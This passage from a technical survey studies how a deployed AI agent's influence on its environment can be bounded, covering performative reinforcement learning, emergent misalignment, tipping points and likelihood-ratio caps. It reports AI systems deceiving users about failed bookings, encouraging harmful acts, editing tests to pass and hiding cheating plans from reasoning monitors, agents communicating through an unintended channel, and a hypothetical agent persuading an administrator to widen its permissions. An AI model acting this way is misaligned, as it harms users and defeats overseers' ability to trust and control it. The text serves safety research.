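Perdomo and colleagues' original paper suggested that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards, could be a case of performative prediction. The first detailed results still assumed bounded sensitivity. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the deployed policy change both the rewards and how the environment moves from one situation to the next. They proved that retraining settles if both respond smoothly to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Their training objective also includes a regulariser, an extra term that stops the best policy from shifting too abruptly.

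Mandal and Radanovic (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extended this to environments with very many situations but a simple linear structure, and tuned the regulariser to the environment's sensitivity. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy rather than a stable one, since the two can differ by a constant amount. They also assume bounded sensitivity, and their guarantee requires a regulariser strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Their regulariser rewards randomness in the policy, so when the environment is more reactive, the objective must weight randomness more and the task less.

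Mandal drops the sensitivity assumption and asks what mixtures of policies can achieve. An agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. The total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is also roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. This number is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

Farina and Perdomo's kind of stability becomes global stability in this setting. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed alternative policy would earn more on average in the environments the mixture produces. The global gap is the most any alternative would gain.

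Regret is harder to control here because an alternative policy would lead the agent into different situations. The alternative's gain is the sum of the benefits of its choices in each situation, weighted by how often it would reach that situation. Those weights depend on the environment's transition rules, which may change every time the developer deploys a new policy.

Local stability instead weights each situation by how often the deployed policy reaches it, which the developer can estimate from the agent's own runs. A single policy is locally stable if, to a first approximation, no small adjustment to it would raise the reward. Mandal's algorithm, a version of the Hedge method, raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards, and does so more strongly in situations the agent visits often. The mixture of all the policies it deploys approaches local stability in any environment,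 even one whose response jumps.

However, the guarantee tightens slowly. With 100 situations, 10 actions and γ at 0.9, the proved bound on the local gap takes about 1.2 million deployments to fall to 1, a tenth of the maximum reward. The guarantee also requires a finite list of situations and actions, which an open-ended agent doesn't have.

### The survival chain

Mandal's survival chain is an environment in which no mixture comes close to global stability. An agent must survive T steps to earn any reward. At each step it chooses between a safe action and one that ends the run with some small probability, say 2%. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action is safe. Once the developer deploys a policy, the environment becomes whichever version gives that policy the lower chance of survival.

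With 100 steps, an agent that chooses evenly between the two actions has a 1% chance of failing at each step, so it survives all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. No policy can do better, because the environment makes failure more likely if the agent favors either action.

An agent that always takes the first action is certain to survive in one version and survives 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time in the other. For an agent that always takes the second action, these rates are reversed. The average survival rate of the two policies is therefore 57% in either version. So whatever mixture the developer deploys, at least one of the two policies would survive at least 57% of the time in the environments that the mixture produces. The mixture itself survives at most 37% of the time, so the incentive to switch is always at least 20 percentage points.

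A mixture of two policies, one leaning very slightly toward the first action and the other toward the second, is still locally stable to any desired accuracy. Each action is safe half the time, so changing the choice at one step gains nothing. The agent gains only by making the same choice at every step, because the chances of survival multiply across steps. With a single step, the global gap would also vanish.

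A developer who saw the 57% figure and deployed the policy "always take the first action" would do worse, because the environment would change and survival would fall to 13%. The near-even mixture is close to the best available policy, but the data it produces always make a different policy look better.

### Limiting the range instead of the slope

Mandal shows that a limit on the transition range r, measured from fixed reference rules, partly restores global stability. The result needs no limit on how the rewards respond. In the survival chain above, r is 0.02. A second version of Hedge, which ignores how often the agent visits each situation, then brings the global gap down toward a floor of

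γr/(1 − γ)³.

The proof replaces the changing rules with the reference rules. An alternative policy's visit frequencies under the real and reference rules differ by at most γr/(1 − γ), summed over all situations. The benefit of a different choice in any one situation is at most 1/(1 − γ). Converting the result to total reward multiplies it by another 1/(1 − γ), so the floor is the product of the three, γr/(1 − γ)³.

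With γ at 0.9 and r at 0.01, the floor is 9 on a scale whose maximum is 10. An r of 0.01 is a strict limit, since no policy can shift the probability of any event at a single step by more than half a percentage point from the reference. Even so, the guarantee does not rule out that some other policy would appear to gain 90% of the maximum reward.

Longer horizons make this much worse. When r reaches (1 − γ)²/γ, the floor equals the maximum possible reward and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. This threshold is about 0.011 for an agent that looks 10 steps ahead, 0.0001 for 100 steps and 0.000001 for 1,000 steps.

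The true gap may be far smaller than the floor. Mandal's lower bound is γr/(8(1 − γ)), or about 0.011 for the same γ and r. The paper describes a floor of this size as unavoidable, but the proof covers only developers with limited data. The proof hides one unusual action among at least 20, and with exactly 20 it applies to developers who have seen at most about 8,300 runs. For the same γ and r, a survival chain of 20 steps has a global gap of at least 0.005 for every mixture, however much data the developer has. Nobody has yet shown whether the worst case is nearer to 0.005 or to 9.

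Other learning agents create a further difficulty. Mandal describes a two-player version of the chain in which the second player, rather than the environment, decides which action is safe. The rules never change, so r is zero, yet an exactly locally stable mixture can have a large global gap. A limit on the environment's range therefore doesn't rule out a large gap unless it also covers what other agents do.

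For a capable agent, r is uncertain and depends partly on what the developer counts as a situation. If the description of each situation includes everything that matters, an agent can have enormous effects without changing the rules, so r can be zero. Even then, a stable policy is only one that earns a high reward, and it may not be safe.

The developer's description of a situation may also leave something out. Suppose it doesn't record permissions, and an open-ended agent persuades an administrator to widen the agent's permissions. A command that always failed now always succeeds, although the described situation is the same. The rules before and after the change are as far apart as possible, so unless restrictions on the agent rule out such changes, r must be at least 1 whatever reference the developer chooses. With γ at 0.9, the floor is then at least 900, on a scale with a maximum of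 10.

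## Why might a capable agent cause large, sudden changes?

In the permissions example, an agent finds one action with an outsized effect and takes it. The argument that capable agents will tend to do this has three parts. First, a small change in training can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Second, even slightly different behaviour can have very different effects on the world. Third, an agent with a goal may search for the actions with the largest effects.

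In the risk bound, the environment's reaction adds at most L times the change in the model. Unstable training can make that change large even when the developer altered very little. Thresholds and tipping points can make L itself large. An agent's search does not change L, but it makes the worst case that L describes common.

### When two options change places

A small change in scores can completely change the behaviour of an agent that always takes the highest-scoring option. Suppose option A scores 0.700 and option B scores 0.699. Raising B's score by 0.002 makes the agent switch from always choosing A to always choosing B.

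In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) works out when reinforcement learning produces such switches. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted rewards that follow if the agent acts optimally from then on. If the developer changes every reward by at most ε, no action's value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.001, this limit is 0.01. So the optimal action stays the same in any situation where its value exceeds the second-best action's by more than 0.02.

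Ties are different. Suppose m actions share the highest value in some situation, and the optimal policy divides its probability evenly among them. Xu's proof adds a tiny amount ε to the value of one of these actions, then works backwards to the rewards that would produce the new values. Those rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε. Yet the favoured action is now the only best one, so it gets all the probability, and the policy has moved by

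(m − 1)/m

in total variation. That is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. Since ε can be as small as we like, no finite constant limits how far the optimal policy moves per unit change in the rewards.

A tiny change in the rewards can only promote an action that was already at or very near the top, so even after a large jump in behavior, the new policy would have earned almost as much under the old rewards. The jump is dangerous when the rewards leave out something important. Suppose a coding agent earns the same reward for repairing a program as for editing the tests that the program fails. A trivial saving in effort can then determine which one it does, although the choice matters a great deal to the program's users.

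Xu argues that language models face such ties constantly, because developers often reward only the final answer. Every chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer then earns the same reward, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

Xu also ran two experiments on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. During training, separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks scored the model's answers. Xu slightly altered the safety reward model in one experiment, keeping everything else the same, and removed about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data in the other. Each change noticeably shifted the trained model's scores on safety and values benchmarks outside its training data.

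These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it. Xu doesn't say how small the change to the reward model was. Each comparison is also between just two trained models, and Xu notes that noise in training makes runs differ too, so noise could explain some of the difference. To demonstrate a jump, an experimenter would have to shrink the change in reward step by step and show that the change in behaviour does not shrink with it.

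The theorem also describes the exact optimum, which real training rarely reaches. Language models usually choose among options at random, with probabilities that training adjusts gradually. Xu proves that rewarding randomness removes the jumps, though it also lowers performance somewhat.

### Narrow training, broad changes in conduct

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on extra examples, provides better evidence that modest changes in training can have large effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an unmentioned security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or offering violent advice, 20%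 of the time on a selected set of questions, most of them unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was almost absent in weaker models.

Their control experiments show how much can depend on a detail of the training data. They trained another model on the same insecure code, but the users in the training data explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for instance for teaching. That model did not become similarly misaligned. The answers in the two training sets were the same, so the wording of the requests determined whether the model's behavior changed far outside coding.

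The change was broad but does not seem to have been sudden. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on either secure or insecure code and tested it every 10 training steps. The two versions began to diverge after about 40 steps. From then on, the log probability that the version trained on insecure code assigned to misaligned choices rose steadily.

Earlier work had reported a sharp transition inside the model during this kind of training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for one while training a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the internal transitions did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Forty examples of safe advice seemed enough to make a misaligned model behave well again, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers made the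 safe answers as short as the risky ones. The effect of a training change is hard to predict when a feature as superficial as answer length can alter it.

Other groups have found the same breadth in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested 8 open models and 13 training sets, using 3,202 test items. Control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no effect.

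Domingues and colleagues warn, however, that the rates in this literature depend heavily on the choice of questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also found two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways, so a single rate gives little information about which situations have changed.

One explanation for the breadth is that the model uses a shared internal feature in many kinds of situation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one small set of directions from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning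 to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards.

The cause of a change in a model's behaviour can be invisible in its training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that models could become misaligned after training only on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even after the researchers had removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

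This breadth matters for the risk bound because δ is the greatest difference between two policies in any situation. A developer who compares the old and new models only on tasks like those in the new training data may miss the largest difference. Unstable training doesn't by itself make the bound unusable, because the developer can test the new model in many other situations before releasing it. But it means that a minor change to the training isn't evidence that δ is small.

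### Thresholds and irreversible acts

A small change in behaviour can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold, such as the cut-off for extra help in Farina and Perdomo's example of Wisconsin schools. Across a population, a spread of scores can smooth out the jump, as it did for the lender, but there is no such averaging when an agent handles a single case. If the cut-off is 0.6 and an agent updating one student's file changes the predicted score from 0.601 to 0.599, that student's prospects change by the full size of the jump.

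Whether this breaks bounded sensitivity depends on how we measure the change in behaviour. If we measure it by the size of the edit, no finite L exists, just as with the coarse lender. If we measure it by δ, the two scores count as different actions however close they are, so an agent that switches from always entering 0.601 to always entering 0.599 has a δ of 1. The earlier limit still holds, with L at most 1 for a single action, but when δ is 1 it allows a change of any size.

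Irreversible acts can greatly change long-run outcomes even when δ is small. Suppose an update raises the probability that an agent deletes the only copy of some records from 0 to 0.001 per run. If someone could restore the records after each run, they would be missing after only about one run in a thousand. If nobody can, the chance that they are gone after 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability of losing the records has then risen by more than 600 times the 0.001 change in the policy.

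### Tipping points

The limit of 1 on L assumes that the environment reacts to a single action rather than to the policy's probabilities. Running many copies of an agent undermines this assumption, because the share of copies that take an action reveals the probability of that action.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each choose independently whether to use a new file format, and everyone else switches to that format once a quarter of the copies use it. If each copy chooses the new format with probability 0.24, about 2,400 copies do so, and the chance of reaching 2,500 is about 1%. At a probability of 0.26, the chance is about 99%. Changing the policy by 0.02 therefore changes the probability that everyone else switches by about 0.98, so L is at least about 49. With only 100 copies, the same policy change would raise that probability by only about 0.18, because the share of copies choosing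 the new format varies more by chance in a small group.

The figure of a quarter comes from laboratory experiments in which groups of people tried to coordinate on a name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last few rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

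The researchers started with a population that had settled on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The population ended up in a mixed state if the number of these committed agents was below a critical number, and the whole population switched once it was reached. The critical number varied widely depending on the model and on whether the population started on the letter it tended to settle on by itself (the stronger convention) or on the alternative (the weaker one).

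| Model and population size | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger convention | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 48 agents | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 24 agents | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 agents | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B, 24 agents | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

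In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this work to sets of eight competing conventions. They used a mathematical model of large populations, checked against simulations, to calculate the smallest committed minority needed for each possible switch. In populations of one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move everyone from one particular word to another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

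They also found that a minority too small to impose its preferred convention directly could sometimes succeed by first moving the population to a third convention. Such shortcuts were rare, with fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention needing a smaller total commitment than the direct switch. But because they exist, a population's resistance to one kind of pressure is weak evidence of its resistance to another.

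Some changes that follow a tipping point don't reverse when their cause is removed. In the mathematical model of opinion in *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a committed minority above a critical size converts the whole population, and the old opinion doesn't return if the minority later shrinks. A developer could not undo a change like this by withdrawing the agent that caused it.

These results show that simple populations can tip, but they are weaker evidence about how often real environments do. The agents in both experiments met at random and had no aim except to match, and the researchers added the committed minorities themselves. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that social simulations with language models are still unreliable, because the models behave inconsistently and show biases.

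### Searching for large effects

Steep places in the environment would matter less if agents rarely came across them. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions. Of these, 999 shift the environment by 0.01 in total variation, and one shifts it by 1. An agent that chooses at random causes an average shift of

(999 × 0.01 + 1)/1,000 ≈ 0.011.

An agent rewarded in proportion to the shift picks the one exceptional action every time. Its average shift is 1, about 91 times as large, although the environment and the available actions are the same.

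Even a partial search raises the average shift. An agent that compares 10 random actions and takes the one with the largest shift causes an average shift of about 0.02, or about 0.11 if it compares 100. A tester who tried 100 random actions would have a 90% chance of missing the exceptional one and concluding that no action shifts the environment by more than 0.01.

L describes the worst case, so a bound with the correct L would still hold. But people estimate L from experience, which mostly reflects typical cases. In Li and colleagues' credit experiment, a guard well below the calculated limit on L still controlled the risk. This can happen because a credit cut-off doesn't search for the point where applicants react most strongly. If an agent does search for that point, a guard below the true L is much more likely to fail.

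An agent can also have reason to cause the shift when it isn't rewarded for the shift itself. If an agent is rewarded for closing a sale, and only the exceptional action closes it, the agent has the same reason to choose that action. The likelihood of a large shift therefore depends on whether actions with large effects also tend to earn high rewards.

### Trained systems that exploit their influence

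In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot's reward comes from its users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, to produce responses that earn a thumbs-up. The training used four kinds of conversation, including therapy-like chats and attempts to book a ticket. Other language models played all the users.

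Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these users rewarded encouragement.

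The researchers then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from details in the conversation and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This resembles the 1,000-action example because training found the few users who could be manipulated.

The result also shows a weakness in bounds that cover a whole population. If the chatbot changes its behaviour with only 2% of users, the distribution of all conversations moves by at most 0.02 in total variation. A developer could therefore certify that the overall change was small even if the chatbot behaved completely differently with those users. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% of users exploitable scored about the same as the original.

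Blocking one harmful strategy sometimes led to another. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Adding safety examples did little to help, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers trained real models on feedback from simulated users, and they concede that some of it was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since a small minority of exploitable people is enough to produce the behaviour. They found similar behaviour after training larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

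Some evidence comes from real people. Xu describes a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback raised evaluators' assessment of a model's answers by 9.4 points, while a measure of the answers' correctness fell by 1.8. The model became more persuasive but not more accurate. The stakes were lower than in the therapy chats, and the people were evaluators, not members of the public seeking help.

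A system can also exploit its influence over software. Xu discusses experiments in which OpenAI researchers trained a version of the o3-mini model to code, using a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The model learned to alter the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. It did not learn to cheat when the grader penalised tampering. In a related experiment, the researchers penalised the model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. It solved more tasks honestly, but when it did cheat, its reasoning almost never revealed the plan.

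Flint and colleagues cite a more open-ended case in which agents meant to run in isolation discovered a shared channel. Within hours they had developed conventions for communicating through it, and within days they had converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Agents can best achieve many goals by changing little. An agent that keeps a server running or reconciles a company's accounts succeeds when little else changes. In the 1,000-action example, an agent rewarded for leaving the environment unchanged will never choose the exceptional action. Its average shift is 0.01, slightly less than that of an agent choosing at random, and better search makes it more reliable. The argument from search therefore applies only to capable agents with certain goals.

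However, developers can't always tell from a goal's description which kind it is. "Earn a thumbs-up from the user" doesn't sound like an instruction to deceive anyone, and it didn't lead the model to deceive most of the simulated users in the therapy chats. The large effects came from a minority of users whose reactions the training process discovered.

The user may also want a large shift. An agent that repairs a fault affecting every customer changes the environment a great deal, and a developer who ruled out all large changes would lose much of the benefit of a capable agent. Total variation distance counts improvements and harms alike, so a large L does not by itself imply a large risk. Placing the sensitivity condition on the distribution of losses, as Li and colleagues do, partly avoids this problem. But the developer must then know how the agent's actions will affect losses not yet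 observed, which is the difficulty the assumption was supposed to solve.

Institutions and physical constraints slow many responses. Banks can hold unusual payments for review, courts take months, and a factory can't immediately double its output when an agent orders more. Many organisations require two people to approve a serious decision, which protects them from a mistaken or dishonest employee and may protect them from an agent too. The convention experiments also offer some evidence of resilience, since overturning a convention took at least a fifth of the population in five of the eight cases in the table. Researchers may also be able to locate thresholds in advance. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* cites controlled experiments published by Andreoni and colleagues in 2021, which showed that measurable features of a human population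 can predict its tipping point.

These safeguards are a good reason to expect a smaller L where they exist. Delay alone helps less. It gives people time to notice a problem and step in, but a test that ends before the environment reacts will miss the reaction. Agents also do much of their work in software, where changing a permission or deleting a file can take effect at once.

None of these experiments shows an agent seeking a discontinuity for its own sake. Williams and colleagues' chatbots pursued positive feedback, and o3-mini pursued passing tests. In the convention experiments, the researchers chose the committed agents' strategy and worked out the indirect routes themselves. The evidence supports the narrower claim that training can find actions with large effects when those actions earn high rewards.

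Even under that narrower claim, average effects are a poor guide to L, because an agent can reach a point of high sensitivity without seeking one. When the actions are few and known, the developer can simply remove those with unusually large effects. In the 1,000-action example, removing the exceptional action lowers the worst case to 0.01, whatever the agent's goal.

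## Can restricting an agent's actions keep its influence bounded?

A developer who can't list all of an open-ended agent's actions can still limit how far its choices depart from those of an earlier agent with a known risk. If the world reacts only to actions, and always by the same rules, this also limits the agent's influence, even where a small change in action can cause a large change in outcome. But small departures add up or multiply over a long task.

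### Two agents in the same world

Suppose a developer replaces an old agent with a new one, and in every situation their action probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation. Over T steps, the probability of any event then differs between the two agents by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

The proof uses a technique called coupling, which runs the two agents side by side in copies of the same world and links their random choices. Suppose the old agent deletes a file with probability 0.300 and the new one with probability 0.301. The coupling draws one random number between 0 and 1, and each agent deletes the file if the number is below its own probability. Each agent still follows its own policy, but their choices differ only when the number falls between 0.300 and 0.301. Choices from any two distributions can be linked in a similar way, so that they match with probability 1 minus the total variation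 distance between the distributions.

As long as the two histories are identical, both agents face the same situation, so their next actions match with probability at least 1 − δ. If the actions match, the world's response has the same distribution in both copies, so using the same random draw for both makes the responses match too. The histories are therefore still identical after T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, and an event can turn out differently in the two copies only if their histories differ.

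With δ at 0.001, the bound is about 1% at 10 steps, 9.5% at 100 and 63% at 1,000. If the old agent fails on 1% of its 100-step tasks, the new one fails on at most about 10.5%.

The proof makes no assumption about what happens after the histories separate, so one different action may change everything that follows. It also covers worlds with memory, since the world's response can depend on the whole history. The bound is never more than Tδ, so bounded sensitivity holds with L = T. The bound can't be improved in general. In the earlier example of an agent that may delete the only copy of some records, the probability of losing them rises by exactly the bound if each run counts as a step.

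### When others react to the policy

The proof fails if the same action can get different responses depending on which of the two agents takes it. Suppose a supplier has read a purchasing agent's code and raises its prices if the agent would accept a first offer more than half the time. Agents that accept with probability 0.4999 and 0.5001 then face different prices before either acts. Limiting the transition range r helps only a little, because the bound becomes 1 − [(1 − δ)(1 − r)]ᵀ. With r at 0.02, the bound is at least 86.7% after 100 steps, however small δ is.

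The supplier can learn the agent's habits during the task without causing harm, because it is then reacting to actions, which are the same in both copies until the histories separate. Knowledge gained elsewhere, such as from the code, earlier runs or other copies of the agent, does cause problems.

A developer could include the other copies by treating them all as one large agent. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies each chose a file format, and a change of 0.02 in their policy almost determined whether everyone else switched. Counting each copy's choice as a step gives a bound of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still correct but so close to 1 that it rules nothing out.

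### Capping the likelihood ratio

A limit on total variation distance protects poorly against rare harms, because it allows the probability of every event to rise by the same amount, however rare the event was. If the limit δ is 0.001, a harm that used to happen once in a billion steps may now happen once in a thousand.

An agent that maximises reward will tend to use this allowance in the worst way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that maximises its expected reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy. It proves that only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, which is a problem if the reward is flawed and the trusted policy would never take those actions.

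A cap on the likelihood ratio avoids this. The developer requires that no action be more than c times as probable under the new policy as under the reference policy. In a single step, a harm with probability p under the reference policy has probability at most cp under the new one. If c is 2, a one-in-a-million harm becomes at most a two-in-a-million harm, and any action with zero probability under the reference policy remains impossible. The cap also limits δ to at most 1 − 1/c, so the coupling bound still applies.

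### Conformal Policy Control

A developer still has to decide how large c can safely be. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses c using data the reference policy already produced.

Consider a customer-service agent with three possible actions. The table shows how a cap of 3 changes its new policy.

| Action | Failure rate | Reference policy | New policy | Capped at 3 times the reference | Rescaled to total 100% |
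|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a standard reply | 0% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Offer a refund | 5% | 9% | 30% | 27% | 33.75% |
| Change the account | 50% | 1% | 20% | 3% | 3.75% |

The overall failure rate is 0.95% under the reference policy, 11.5% under the new policy and about 3.6% under the capped one. The capped probabilities add up to only 80%, and rescaling them raises the largest ratio from 3 to 3.75, so the final ratio can exceed the number the developer sets.

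The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance but can estimate the capped policy's risk by reweighting past conversations. Suppose the reference policy handled 2,000 conversations, with 9 failures among the refunds and 10 among the account changes. Both actions are 3.75 times as likely under the capped policy, so each of these failures counts 3.75 times. That gives an estimated 19 × 3.75 = 71.25 failures in 2,000 conversations, or about 3.6%.

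Prinster and colleagues start from a cap so small that rescaling gives back the reference policy, then raise it in steps. At each step they add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that any new case could have. They stop when the reweighted average exceeds the tolerance and use the last cap that passed. Estimating the risk at many caps and choosing the largest one that looks safe would be a mistake, because some estimates will be too low by chance and this rule favours them.

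In the example, adding the imaginary case raises the estimate at a cap of 3 to 75/2,003.75, or 3.7%. This cap passes if the tolerance is 5% and all the smaller caps have passed. For the uncapped policy, each account change counts 20 times and the estimate is 12.4%.

The agent must then act according to the capped policy. For a language model, nobody can calculate the rescaled probabilities, because there are too many possible outputs to sum over. Rejection sampling avoids this calculation. The system draws an output from the new policy and accepts it with probability 1 if its likelihood ratio is at most c, and with probability c divided by the ratio otherwise. If c is 2 and an output is 10 times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy, the system accepts it one time in five. After a rejection, it draws again. When c is small, drawing from the reference policy instead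 leads to fewer rejections.

The method guarantees that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss and s measures how unstable the choice of cap is. More exactly, s is the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one case in the data is replaced by another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and s is 0.01, the expected loss is at most 5.95%.

This result needs a smoothness condition on the agent's own policy. A small relative change in c must cause only a small change in the capped policy's probabilities, which the cap's design ensures. The loss can jump from one action to the next, so the developer doesn't need to know how steeply the world responds to a change in the action.

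### Experiments and guarantees

The first of three experiments in the main paper by Prinster and colleagues tests a related method for choosing a threshold and has no policy to cap. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those kept was at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

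In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and the researchers labelled some records as forbidden. On three datasets, covering robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and healthcare use, the method held the rate of forbidden choices to the 20% target while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than it was without the restriction.

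The third experiment is the closest to an agent exploring by itself. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial test designed to resemble protein design. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. With the cap, the researchers could hold that share near a chosen level. Levels above 60% gave slightly better final results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These levels are far above anything a developer would accept for a serious harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

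All these guarantees are averages over possible past datasets, so the risk may exceed the target for the particular dataset a developer has. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) calculates that with 500 past cases and a 10% target, the true error rate of ordinary prediction sets exceeds the target 48% of the time. The paper provides a correction that, with high probability, keeps the risk below the target at every sample size as data accumulate. If the environment has shifted, however, the method requires the developer to know how much more or less likely each case has become.

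In November 2026, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, by Guo, Prinster and colleagues, extended the stronger kind of guarantee to policies that a developer updates repeatedly. The method adds a safety margin that covers the largest underestimate of risk across all the candidate policies. If that underestimate is at most 2 percentage points with 95% probability, a developer with a 5% tolerance can choose any candidate whose estimated risk is 3% or less. The margin comes from a statistical approximation, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. Guo and colleagues also point out that the original theorem requires exact weights, which nobody can compute over many rounds, and that Prinster and colleagues used approximate weights without showing how close the approximation was.

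Neither method allows for an environment that changes in response to the agent. Prinster and colleagues assume that the same kinds of situation keep arriving and that an action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it. Only the policy's action probabilities then change, and the developer knows those exactly. Guo and colleagues assume that each situation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. An agent on a long task breaks this assumption even if the world's rules never change, because its earlier actions determine which situations it meets later.

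### How caps compound

One response is to treat a whole task as a single action and apply the cap to the agent's entire sequence of choices. The reweighting is then valid again if the rules of the world are fixed. But the likelihood ratio of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so with a cap of c per step, the ratio for a task of T steps can be as large as cᵀ.

| Cap per step | Factor after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
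|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 13,800 | more than 10⁴¹ |

Over 1,000 steps, a cap of 1.01 can let the probability of a harm rise from one in a million to about 2%, even if the agent never takes an unusual action. Suppose the harm occurs only if the agent never stops to check with a person, and the reference policy has a 98.6% chance of carrying on without checking at each step. It completes 1,000 steps without a check in about one in a million runs. The cap lets a new policy raise the chance at each step to 99.6%, so it completes 1,000 steps without a check in about 2% of runs.

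Even so, the cap does much better here than the coupling bound alone. A cap of 1.01 limits δ to about 0.0099, which makes the coupling bound for 1,000 steps more than 99.99%.

The developer can instead cap the ratio for the whole task. With a total cap of 10, a one-in-a-million harm stays below one in 100,000 however many steps the agent takes. But if the cap is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it allows a ratio of only 1.0023 per step.

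Using a cap to bound the new policy's risk also requires a good estimate of the reference policy's risk. As in the opening example, 1,000 complete runs without a failure support a claim that the reference policy's failure rate is below 0.3%. With a total cap of 10, the developer can then claim only that the new policy's failure rate is below 3%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 30,000 runs of the reference policy without a failure.

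### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a way to get the most out of a fixed cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea by contrast with an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

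No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so a quantilizer obeys a cap of c = 1/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

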